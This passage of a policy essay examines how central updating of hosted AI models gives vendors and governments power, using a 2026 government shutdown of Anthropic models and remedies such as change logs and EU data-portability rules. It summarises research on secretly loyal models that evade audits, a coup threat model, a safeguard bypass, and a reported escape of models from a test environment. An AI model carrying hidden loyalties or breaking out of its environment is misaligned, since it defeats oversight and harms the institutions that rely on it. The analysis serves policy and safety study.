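of all the decisions.

If officials use models to draft half of all rulings on disability benefits, one vendor supplies 40 percent of those models, and officials sign nine in ten of the drafts it alters, the vendor could change 18 percent of the rulings. If officials checked carefully and signed only one altered draft in ten, it could change 2 percent. A vendor with 5 percent of the market could change at most 2.5 percent, even if officials signed every draft without checking.

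Someone with authority over several vendors has a larger *m*. Menlo Ventures estimated that three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, together had 88 percent of the enterprise market. With *m* at 0.88, the share of altered rulings rises from 18 to about 40 percent. Competition between the three protects customers from any one of them, but it gives much less protection from a government that can give orders to them all.

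A hidden change to a model can push its rulings in a chosen direction. A shutdown is impossible to refuse but obvious to everyone. By itself it can only stop work, although the threat of one may win concessions.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order said it created no mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners.

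Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The government feared that attackers could use the method to get help with cyberattacks. An official said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours ...", as quoted in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

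The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its other models stayed available.

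Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said it had seen the method expose only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no leading developer could release anything new if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

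Anthropic later tested the claim on eight other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon report contained one working demonstration of an attack on a flaw, and all eight models could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

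Some observers suspected retaliation, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military use. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. One security researcher said that a firm that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government never publicly identified a specific threat, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it overreacted.

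### Who lost access, and what Anthropic agreed to

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software lost access to it along with everyone else. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the suspension could interrupt service even for firms whose staff were all American. It told clients to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that might call the models, especially any that switched to the newest model automatically. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that close US allies were already relying on Mythos for cybersecurity work.

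Few ordinary customers can have relied heavily on the public models, which had been out for only three days, and most could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would have done far more harm.

On June 26 the Department allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

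Anthropic also announced that it would let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release, tell them quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, give staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. The Atlantic Council points out that the two sides negotiated in private and that the episode left no public criteria that another developer could use to predict when it might receive such an order.

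Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier, without having to retrain Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The classifier blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time and passes those requests to Opus 4.8, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government's power came from Anthropic's hosting of the models. The comparison of learning and held weights suggested that hosting would give the same control over a model that learns.

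The vendor was also under pressure. Anthropic lost the use of its best products for 18 days and took on new obligations. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that a continuing risk of shutdowns could hinder the sale.

The order probably affected other vendors too. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind such requests. The Center often criticizes the administration, but the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objected. Its paper *The Fable Fiasco* called the order the preclearance regime that the June 2 executive order had disclaimed.

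### Hubs, surveillance and chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) described this kind of power in the networks that carry money and information across borders. Such networks tend to develop hubs, because a new member gains most by connecting where many others already are. Companies build hubs to save money, but a state with authority over a hub can use it against other countries.

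Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a network hub. In the panopticon effect, the state collects information that passes through the hub. In the chokepoint effect, it cuts others off from the hub. Both require legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let the state give the necessary orders. In 2019 they judged that the United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. They judged that the United States could also collect information through the internet, but had no institutions that would let it demand that other states be cut off.

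The Commerce Department claimed a power over a hosted model that Farrell and Newman thought the United States did not have over the internet. Reddie explains that the weights of a hosted model normally stay on American servers and only access to the model crosses borders. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls applying export law to the mere use of a model unprecedented, and describes doubts about whether the law allows it. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did not settle whether the order was legal.

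The panopticon effect was weaker. Anthropic had required customers' data for Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it agreed to report malicious activity. This does not let officials read ordinary conversations, but the records exist if an agency later demands them.

AI vendors are weaker hubs than SWIFT in one respect, because a hospital can change models on its own, while a bank gains little from joining a rival payment network unless other banks join too. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. Language models come close to that exception for routine work, but not for customers who need the best models, because the leading vendors are all under American jurisdiction.

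A government can also weaken a chokepoint by using it, because each use gives foreign customers another reason to switch to vendors outside its control, even when switching is hard. After the shutdown, some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source warned that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American models.

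Governments may prefer less drastic measures. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the United States could give different countries different versions of the same system. Vendors already have routers and filters that could do this. A foreign ministry might then get a weaker model than its American counterpart and find it hard to tell how much weaker it is.

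Some vendors might welcome the arrangement. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), written just before the shutdown, points out that the June 2 order does not define a trusted partner and relies on classified tests to decide which models it covers. Leading firms could use their influence over such a process to keep newcomers out. In that case, customers could not count on vendors to resist the government. Anthropic resisted for a few hours but ended up promising much closer cooperation.

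### Using alignment to censor

A government may care more about a model's answers than about who can use the model. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend, also produces tools for censors. The methods used to train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also be used to train it to refuse questions about a massacre.

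Someone can change a model by removing material before pre-training, by fine-tuning it, or by adding system prompts and filters after training. Removing material before pre-training changes what the model knows, but it is expensive and requires access to the whole training process. The later methods cost less but change the model less deeply.

The best evidence is from China, where rules require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the regulator makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Reporters also saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because of a filter.

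There is less evidence from outside China and other authoritarian states. Ball and Hackemann mention pressure from the Trump administration to remove instructions about diversity, and they cite xAI's changes to Grok as an example of a vendor acting on its own. The Center for American Progress worries that the government could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, but gives no evidence that it has.

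Central updates make censorship easier to spread. A vendor that wants to sell in a country with strict censorship rules may find it cheaper to apply those rules to everyone than to maintain a separate version. A filter on a hosted model can then reach users in other countries within minutes. Censorship can also spread without the vendor intending it. Western models have repeated censored views when users write in simplified Chinese, according to studies that Ball and Hackemann cite, because censorship has shaped the text available for training.

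### A hidden loyalty

Censorship usually leaves signs, such as refusals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the less visible danger that the head of an AI project could train models to serve that person secretly while appearing to work normally for everyone else. The paper is mainly about future systems with much greater abilities and authority than today's. Its argument about hidden loyalties has four premises.

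1. A small group controls the training of widely used models and can evade internal checks.
2. It can train in a loyalty that stays hidden during tests and ordinary use.
3. Governments, armed forces or major companies give those models enough authority for the loyalty to matter.
4. AI has replaced so many staff that too few people are left to notice and refuse.

The fourth premise connects hidden loyalties with coups. Anyone who tries to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. A leader who used AI systems in their place would need far fewer supporters.

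The second premise has some experimental support. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a narrow hidden loyalty into small open models. Outside tests mostly missed it, but checks of the training data could find it. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which hidden behavior survived safety training, and others in which investigators recovered some hidden goals by examining a model's internal workings. These results do not show whether a broad loyalty could survive years of varied use in a leading model, which is a much harder question.

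Checking the training data may be the best defense, but customers of a hosted model can't do it because they see only the output. An insider who controls training may also control who sees the data, so internal checks are of little use unless someone independent can inspect the full record of what went into the model.

A secretly loyal model would be dangerous even if its maker sold it once and never updated it. Control of a shared update channel increases the danger, because one training run could affect every institution that uses the model. An insider with that control could also choose when to add the loyalty and when to remove it. A defense ministry might thoroughly test one version, then receive an update that contains the loyalty, and the insider could remove it again before an investigation. A ministry that pinned a snapshot would be safe from later changes only until the vendor retired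 that version.

Sharing a model could also make a hidden loyalty easier to discover. Suppose 1,000 institutions use the model and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of finding the loyalty in a year. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent, and a single discovery would warn them all. If the loyalty appeared only in very rare situations and each institution's chance were 0.01 percent, the combined chance would be about 10 percent. It would be lower still if their tests all had the same gaps.

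Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for hidden loyalties and give several outside parties access to their most advanced systems. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. In the formula above, using several vendors lowers *m*. It also gives an institution a second model to check suspicious answers against, unless both models learned the same flaw from shared training data.

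### Losing influence without a plot

People might lose control of their institutions even if no vendor or official tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI does more of the work, those in charge have less reason to respond to everyone else. For example, a state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less need to listen to its citizens.

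This argument would apply even if hundreds of firms sold models and every customer held its own weights and controlled updates to them. Competition might speed up the process, because a company that kept its human staff could lose business to one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore give little support to the claim that centralized retraining creates political power, but they do give a reason to expect institutions to rely on models more. That would raise *u* and give more influence to anyone who controlled the updates.

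### What limits this power

In June 2026, customers could switch to a rival vendor the same evening. Switching would not have helped if the government had given OpenAI and Google the same order, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to hold back its newest model. Rivals limit what a single vendor or insider can do, as long as institutions have kept the ability to switch.

Courts can restrain a government, though often slowly. According to EFF, a digital rights group, a preliminary injunction kept the administration's earlier sanctions against Anthropic from taking effect, and those sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. But in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Department of War's exclusion of the company. Courts may be less able to restrain vendors. Ball and Hackemann point out that the U.S. Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering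 a model to censor, but might partly protect a private company that chose to slant its own model.

Staff can also refuse to make a change. Training a leading model takes many people, and any of them might object to a strange instruction or tell a reporter. This safeguard is weaker for changes that one person can make alone, such as the edit to Grok's instructions in May 2025. It also gives little protection against a lawful order, since employees could be prosecuted for ignoring it. If AI systems take over more of the training work, fewer people will be able to object.

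Open weights that people have already downloaded are the hardest for a government or vendor to control. Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain a model once its developer has published it. A government can still forbid its own companies to run a model, but it has to enforce the ban on each company, whereas in June it had to send only one letter.

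## What central updating protects, and how its power can be limited

A vendor can repair a hosted model for all its users, but nobody can recall or repair weights that other people have already downloaded, even after someone finds that they help with a dangerous task. Limits on vendors' control could slow repairs to hosted models, and so may reduce safety.

### The case for central control

For example, when Claude Fable 5 returned after Anthropic's June 2026 repair, every user got the new classifier, including anyone who had hoped to use the method Amazon's researchers found.

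The open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the same attack. Its developer, Moonshot, can filter requests on its own machines and publish a safer version, but it cannot add a filter to anyone else's copy, and an attacker would keep using the old version. Anthropic considered this weakness minor, but Moonshot would have the same problem with a serious one.

Central control matters less for faults that nobody wants. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI could return everyone to the previous version within days. A hospital running an open model with the same fault would have to learn of it, then download, test and install new weights. Most hospitals would want to do this, though some would take months. But OpenAI's update channel had also delivered the fault to everyone, and a hospital that tested new weights before installing them might have avoided it.

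Fixed weights also give regulators something definite to test. Wilf-Townsend points out that an audit before release can measure how much a model would help someone build a bioweapon, but not what the model might later learn in a university laboratory. This supports freezing models more than hosting them, because an open-weight model is just as fixed on the day its developer publishes it. The advantage of hosting is that users can't retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

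Central control also makes it clearer who is responsible. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer makes sure that its model does not discriminate by race, and a software company retrains the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it in a way that gradually and unintentionally trains it to discriminate. The agent causes the harm, but the developer is better able to prevent it. With most hosted models today, the firm that understands the model best also controls it.

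European regulators rely on having such a firm to deal with. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

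Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* argues that safety comes from correcting errors, which works better when many capable people can look for them. The two repairs partly support this, since outsiders noticed both faults, but the vendor could then fix each one for everyone.

### Longer notice and a right to stay

A legal right to keep using a snapshot for, say, two years would weaken step 4, because the vendor could no longer decide alone when a customer had to move. It would also reduce the vendor's leverage in step 6 by giving the customer time to find another supplier. Vendors' current notice periods are only policies, which they can change.

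Someone would have to pay for the machines that keep an old model running. If an old flagship model cost $2 million a year to run, 40 customers could split the bill at $50,000 each. If 36 of them left, the remaining four would owe $500,000 each, unless the vendor spread the cost over customers who had already moved to newer models.

A right to keep an old snapshot would also protect a customer who wanted it for its weaknesses. The right would therefore need an exception for dangerous faults, but a broad exception would let a vendor call almost any retirement a safety measure. One compromise would let the vendor change the filters in front of an old snapshot but not its weights. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 this way. But a filter may not fix a fault that affects everything the model writes, and a vendor can also use filters to make a model worse.

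### Public records of changes

A vendor could publish a dated record of every change to a model's weights, standing instructions, filters and routing. This would weaken step 4 less than a right to stay would, because the vendor would still decide what to change. But it could no longer make changes quietly. An insurer whose claims model had become less accurate could check what had changed that week.

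Keeping the record would take little effort. The main danger is that attackers could learn from an entry about a new filter which weakness to try on other models. The vendor could repair the fault at once and publish the details a few weeks later, so keeping the record need not slow corrections.

Vendors have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle ChatGPT updates, and xAI published Grok's system prompt. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document relevant information and publish summaries of their training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Firms that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if the provider's documentation falls short. These measures still don't provide a full public record of changes.

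Such a record also depends on the vendor's honesty. An insider who trained a secret loyalty into a model would be unlikely to list it. Even regulators may have to rely on what vendors disclose. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

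### Staged release

In a staged release, the vendor gives a new version to a small share of users and waits before giving it to the rest. If a vendor with 100 million users starts with 1 percent and catches a fault at that stage, the fault reaches one million people instead of 100 million.

This works best for common faults. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 will probably reach about ten of the first million users, but one that affects one in 10 million has only about a 10 percent chance of reaching any of them. Users also have to recognize the fault, and the first users of the sycophantic GPT-4o apparently did not.

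Staged release limits the harm a vendor can do by accident through its control over updates (step 4). It does not make it easier for customers to leave or give them a say in what changes. It takes few resources, and CrowdStrike adopted it after its 2024 outage.

The conflict with speed arises when the new version is itself a correction. Suppose the old fault harms *h* people a day and the first stage lasts *t* days. The correction has a probability *p* of containing a fault of its own, which would harm *H* people if everyone got it at once. If the first stage would reveal that fault, and the two kinds of harm are equally serious, staging is worthwhile when

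*pH* > *ht*.

If staging a correction takes one day, and there is a 1 percent chance that the correction is bad and puts a million people at risk, the vendor should stage it unless the old fault harms more than 10,000 people a day. Requiring staging for every update would therefore do the most damage in the worst emergencies. A rule could instead allow immediate corrections if the vendor explained them afterwards. Going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did, is usually safer than rushing out a new one, because people already know how the earlier version behaves.

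### Weights held by a third party

Some software buyers have the maker deposit its source code with a third party, which releases the code if the maker goes bankrupt. A vendor could deposit a model's weights in the same way. This would weaken step 4 by making retirement less final, and step 6 by making a threat to withdraw the model less serious. It would not help a customer that needed the next version.

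The third party would do better to run the model for customers than to give them the weights, because it could still repair or withdraw a model running on its own machines. It would need suitable chips, the vendor's software and engineers who understood both. The Department of War's version of Claude suggests this is feasible, since Anthropic cannot access or shut down the deployed model. No leading vendor appears to have deposited weights with an independent custodian for ordinary customers. Anthropic has promised to preserve its weights, but it keeps them itself.

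A second copy gives thieves another target. The agreement also conflicts directly with safety if the vendor withdraws a model because it is dangerous and the custodian has to put it back into service. The agreement could allow release after bankruptcy or ordinary retirement, but keep a model withdrawn for safety offline while an outside expert reviewed the decision. Customers would be without the model during the review. A custodian in the United States also would not protect them from a government order like the one in June 2026, because officials could send the custodian the same letter.

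A competition authority might someday force a vendor to share a model. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes a 1956 antitrust settlement that made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 percent, and the settlement revealed inventions that AT&T had kept off the market, including the answering machine. The precedent is imperfect because a court can stop someone from using a patent but can't retrieve every copy of a model's weights.

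### Taking data and models to another vendor

A right to take fine-tuned weights, stored memory and other records to a new vendor would weaken step 5. The closest law in force is the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and gives customers of "data processing services" a right to move to another provider or to their own machines. Hannes Snellman's *Switching between data processing services* reproduces the rules. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, though the customer can extend that period once. The provider must keep the service running during the switch.

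This probably would not let an insurer keep GPT-4.1 past its shutdown date. The provider must keep providing the contracted services, but the contract may allow it to retire individual models.

It is also unsettled which AI services the Act covers. A covered service must provide on-demand access to a shared pool of configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model businesses reach through a metered API is hard to exclude, and that platforms such as Amazon Bedrock are clearly covered. An ordinary consumer chatbot probably is not covered, because its users pay for answers rather than computing. Business versions of chatbots may be covered if customers can manage workspaces and deploy fine-tuned models.

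Draft guidance from the Dutch competition regulator leaves room to argue about whether even APIs meet the definition. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*, the regulator counts only customers who use a service precisely for its shared computing capacity. A vendor could argue that an insurer pays for decisions about claims rather than for computing capacity. But the regulator would interpret the definition broadly if a service clearly met every part of it but one.

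If the Act does cover the insurer's API, the insurer's rights depend on what it wants to take.

| What the insurer wants to take | Whether the Data Act covers it |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts, documents and training examples | Yes, as input data |
| The model's past answers | Probably, as output data |
| Notes stored by the vendor's memory feature | Probably, as data from the insurer's use |
| Its own software and settings | Yes, if it may use them independently of the contract |
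| A fine-tuned version of a closed model | Probably not |

The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) counts output data as exportable, although Gauci writes that the Act provides no way to obtain model outputs as such. The FAQ and Gauci agree more closely on model weights. The FAQ excludes a provider's intellectual property and trade secrets, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 contains OpenAI's model. A law that made OpenAI hand over the fine-tuned model would in effect release GPT-4.1. Handing over an adapter would reveal much less, but an adapter only works with the same base model, so a right to export adapters would mainly help customers who build on open-weight models.

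Moving records and notes carries little safety risk beyond the possible exposure of private information in them. But the right to take past answers may not include permission to train another model on them.

From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for the switch itself. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that customers may still have to pay early termination penalties, engineers to reconnect their software, and two providers at once during the move. The old provider does not have to rebuild the service elsewhere. If $6,000 of the insurer's $600,000 switching cost was for exporting data, the ban would reduce the extra its vendor could charge from $25,000 a month to $24,750.

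The Act may help more through its disclosure rules. Vendors' contracts must list the data that customers can take with them, and vendors must warn customers about services that are very difficult or impossible to leave. An insurer could learn before signing that it would not be able to take its fine-tuned model with it if it left.

These rules may change. Gauci says the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, would give providers stronger grounds to refuse requests that threaten trade secrets. Member state governments agreed on their position on simplifying EU data rules only in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

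### Rules for modifying a model

In most cases, the AI Act does not affect vendors' power by making it expensive for customers to change models themselves, because few customers come near the threshold for counting as a provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, the most capable class.

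Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/5,000 of the lower threshold. A customer that crossed that threshold would normally have to document only its own changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the customer would take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

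The thresholds do not apply to the original vendor. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any later training by the vendor counts as part of the same model's lifecycle and does not create a new model. This exemption has limited effect because the vendor already has the full duties of a provider. But even heavy retraining does not start a new approval process, and the Act sets no minimum notice for retiring a model.

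The United States appears to have no federal rule requiring AI vendors to give notice before they retire a model or to help customers take their data elsewhere. The June 2026 executive order concerns the government's early access to new models. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but it does not require them to keep the old one available. An American insurer that wants more protection than its vendor's policy offers has to negotiate for it.

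### Public or shared training capacity

The other limits leave vendors as the main source of new models, but public or shared training capacity would weaken step 3 by letting more organizations make lasting changes. Konwinski proposes a research commons with large amounts of computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest labs, which he says spend billions on a new frontier model.

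A hospital might not need to pay for retraining alone. If 1,000 hospitals shared the cost of a medical version of Chen and colleagues' $40 million retraining project, each would pay $40,000. They would still have to run the model and would depend on someone continuing to publish good base models.

In June 2026, the European Commission took an early step by proposing the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which contains measures to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI industry. Corrigan recommends more competition among the companies that supply computing power, and warns that a few developers with nearly identical models would share the same weaknesses. Having more groups train models independently would reduce that danger, but only if they didn't all start from the same base model.

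If more organizations could train powerful models, there would also be more places where safety work could go wrong and more developers for regulators to supervise. If the hospitals' shared lab published its weights, it could not correct a dangerous fault in every copy. If it kept the weights and hosted the model, it could fix faults quickly, but the hospitals would depend on it for updates. Public ownership might keep prices down, but it could give a government more direct control over the model than it has over a private vendor's.
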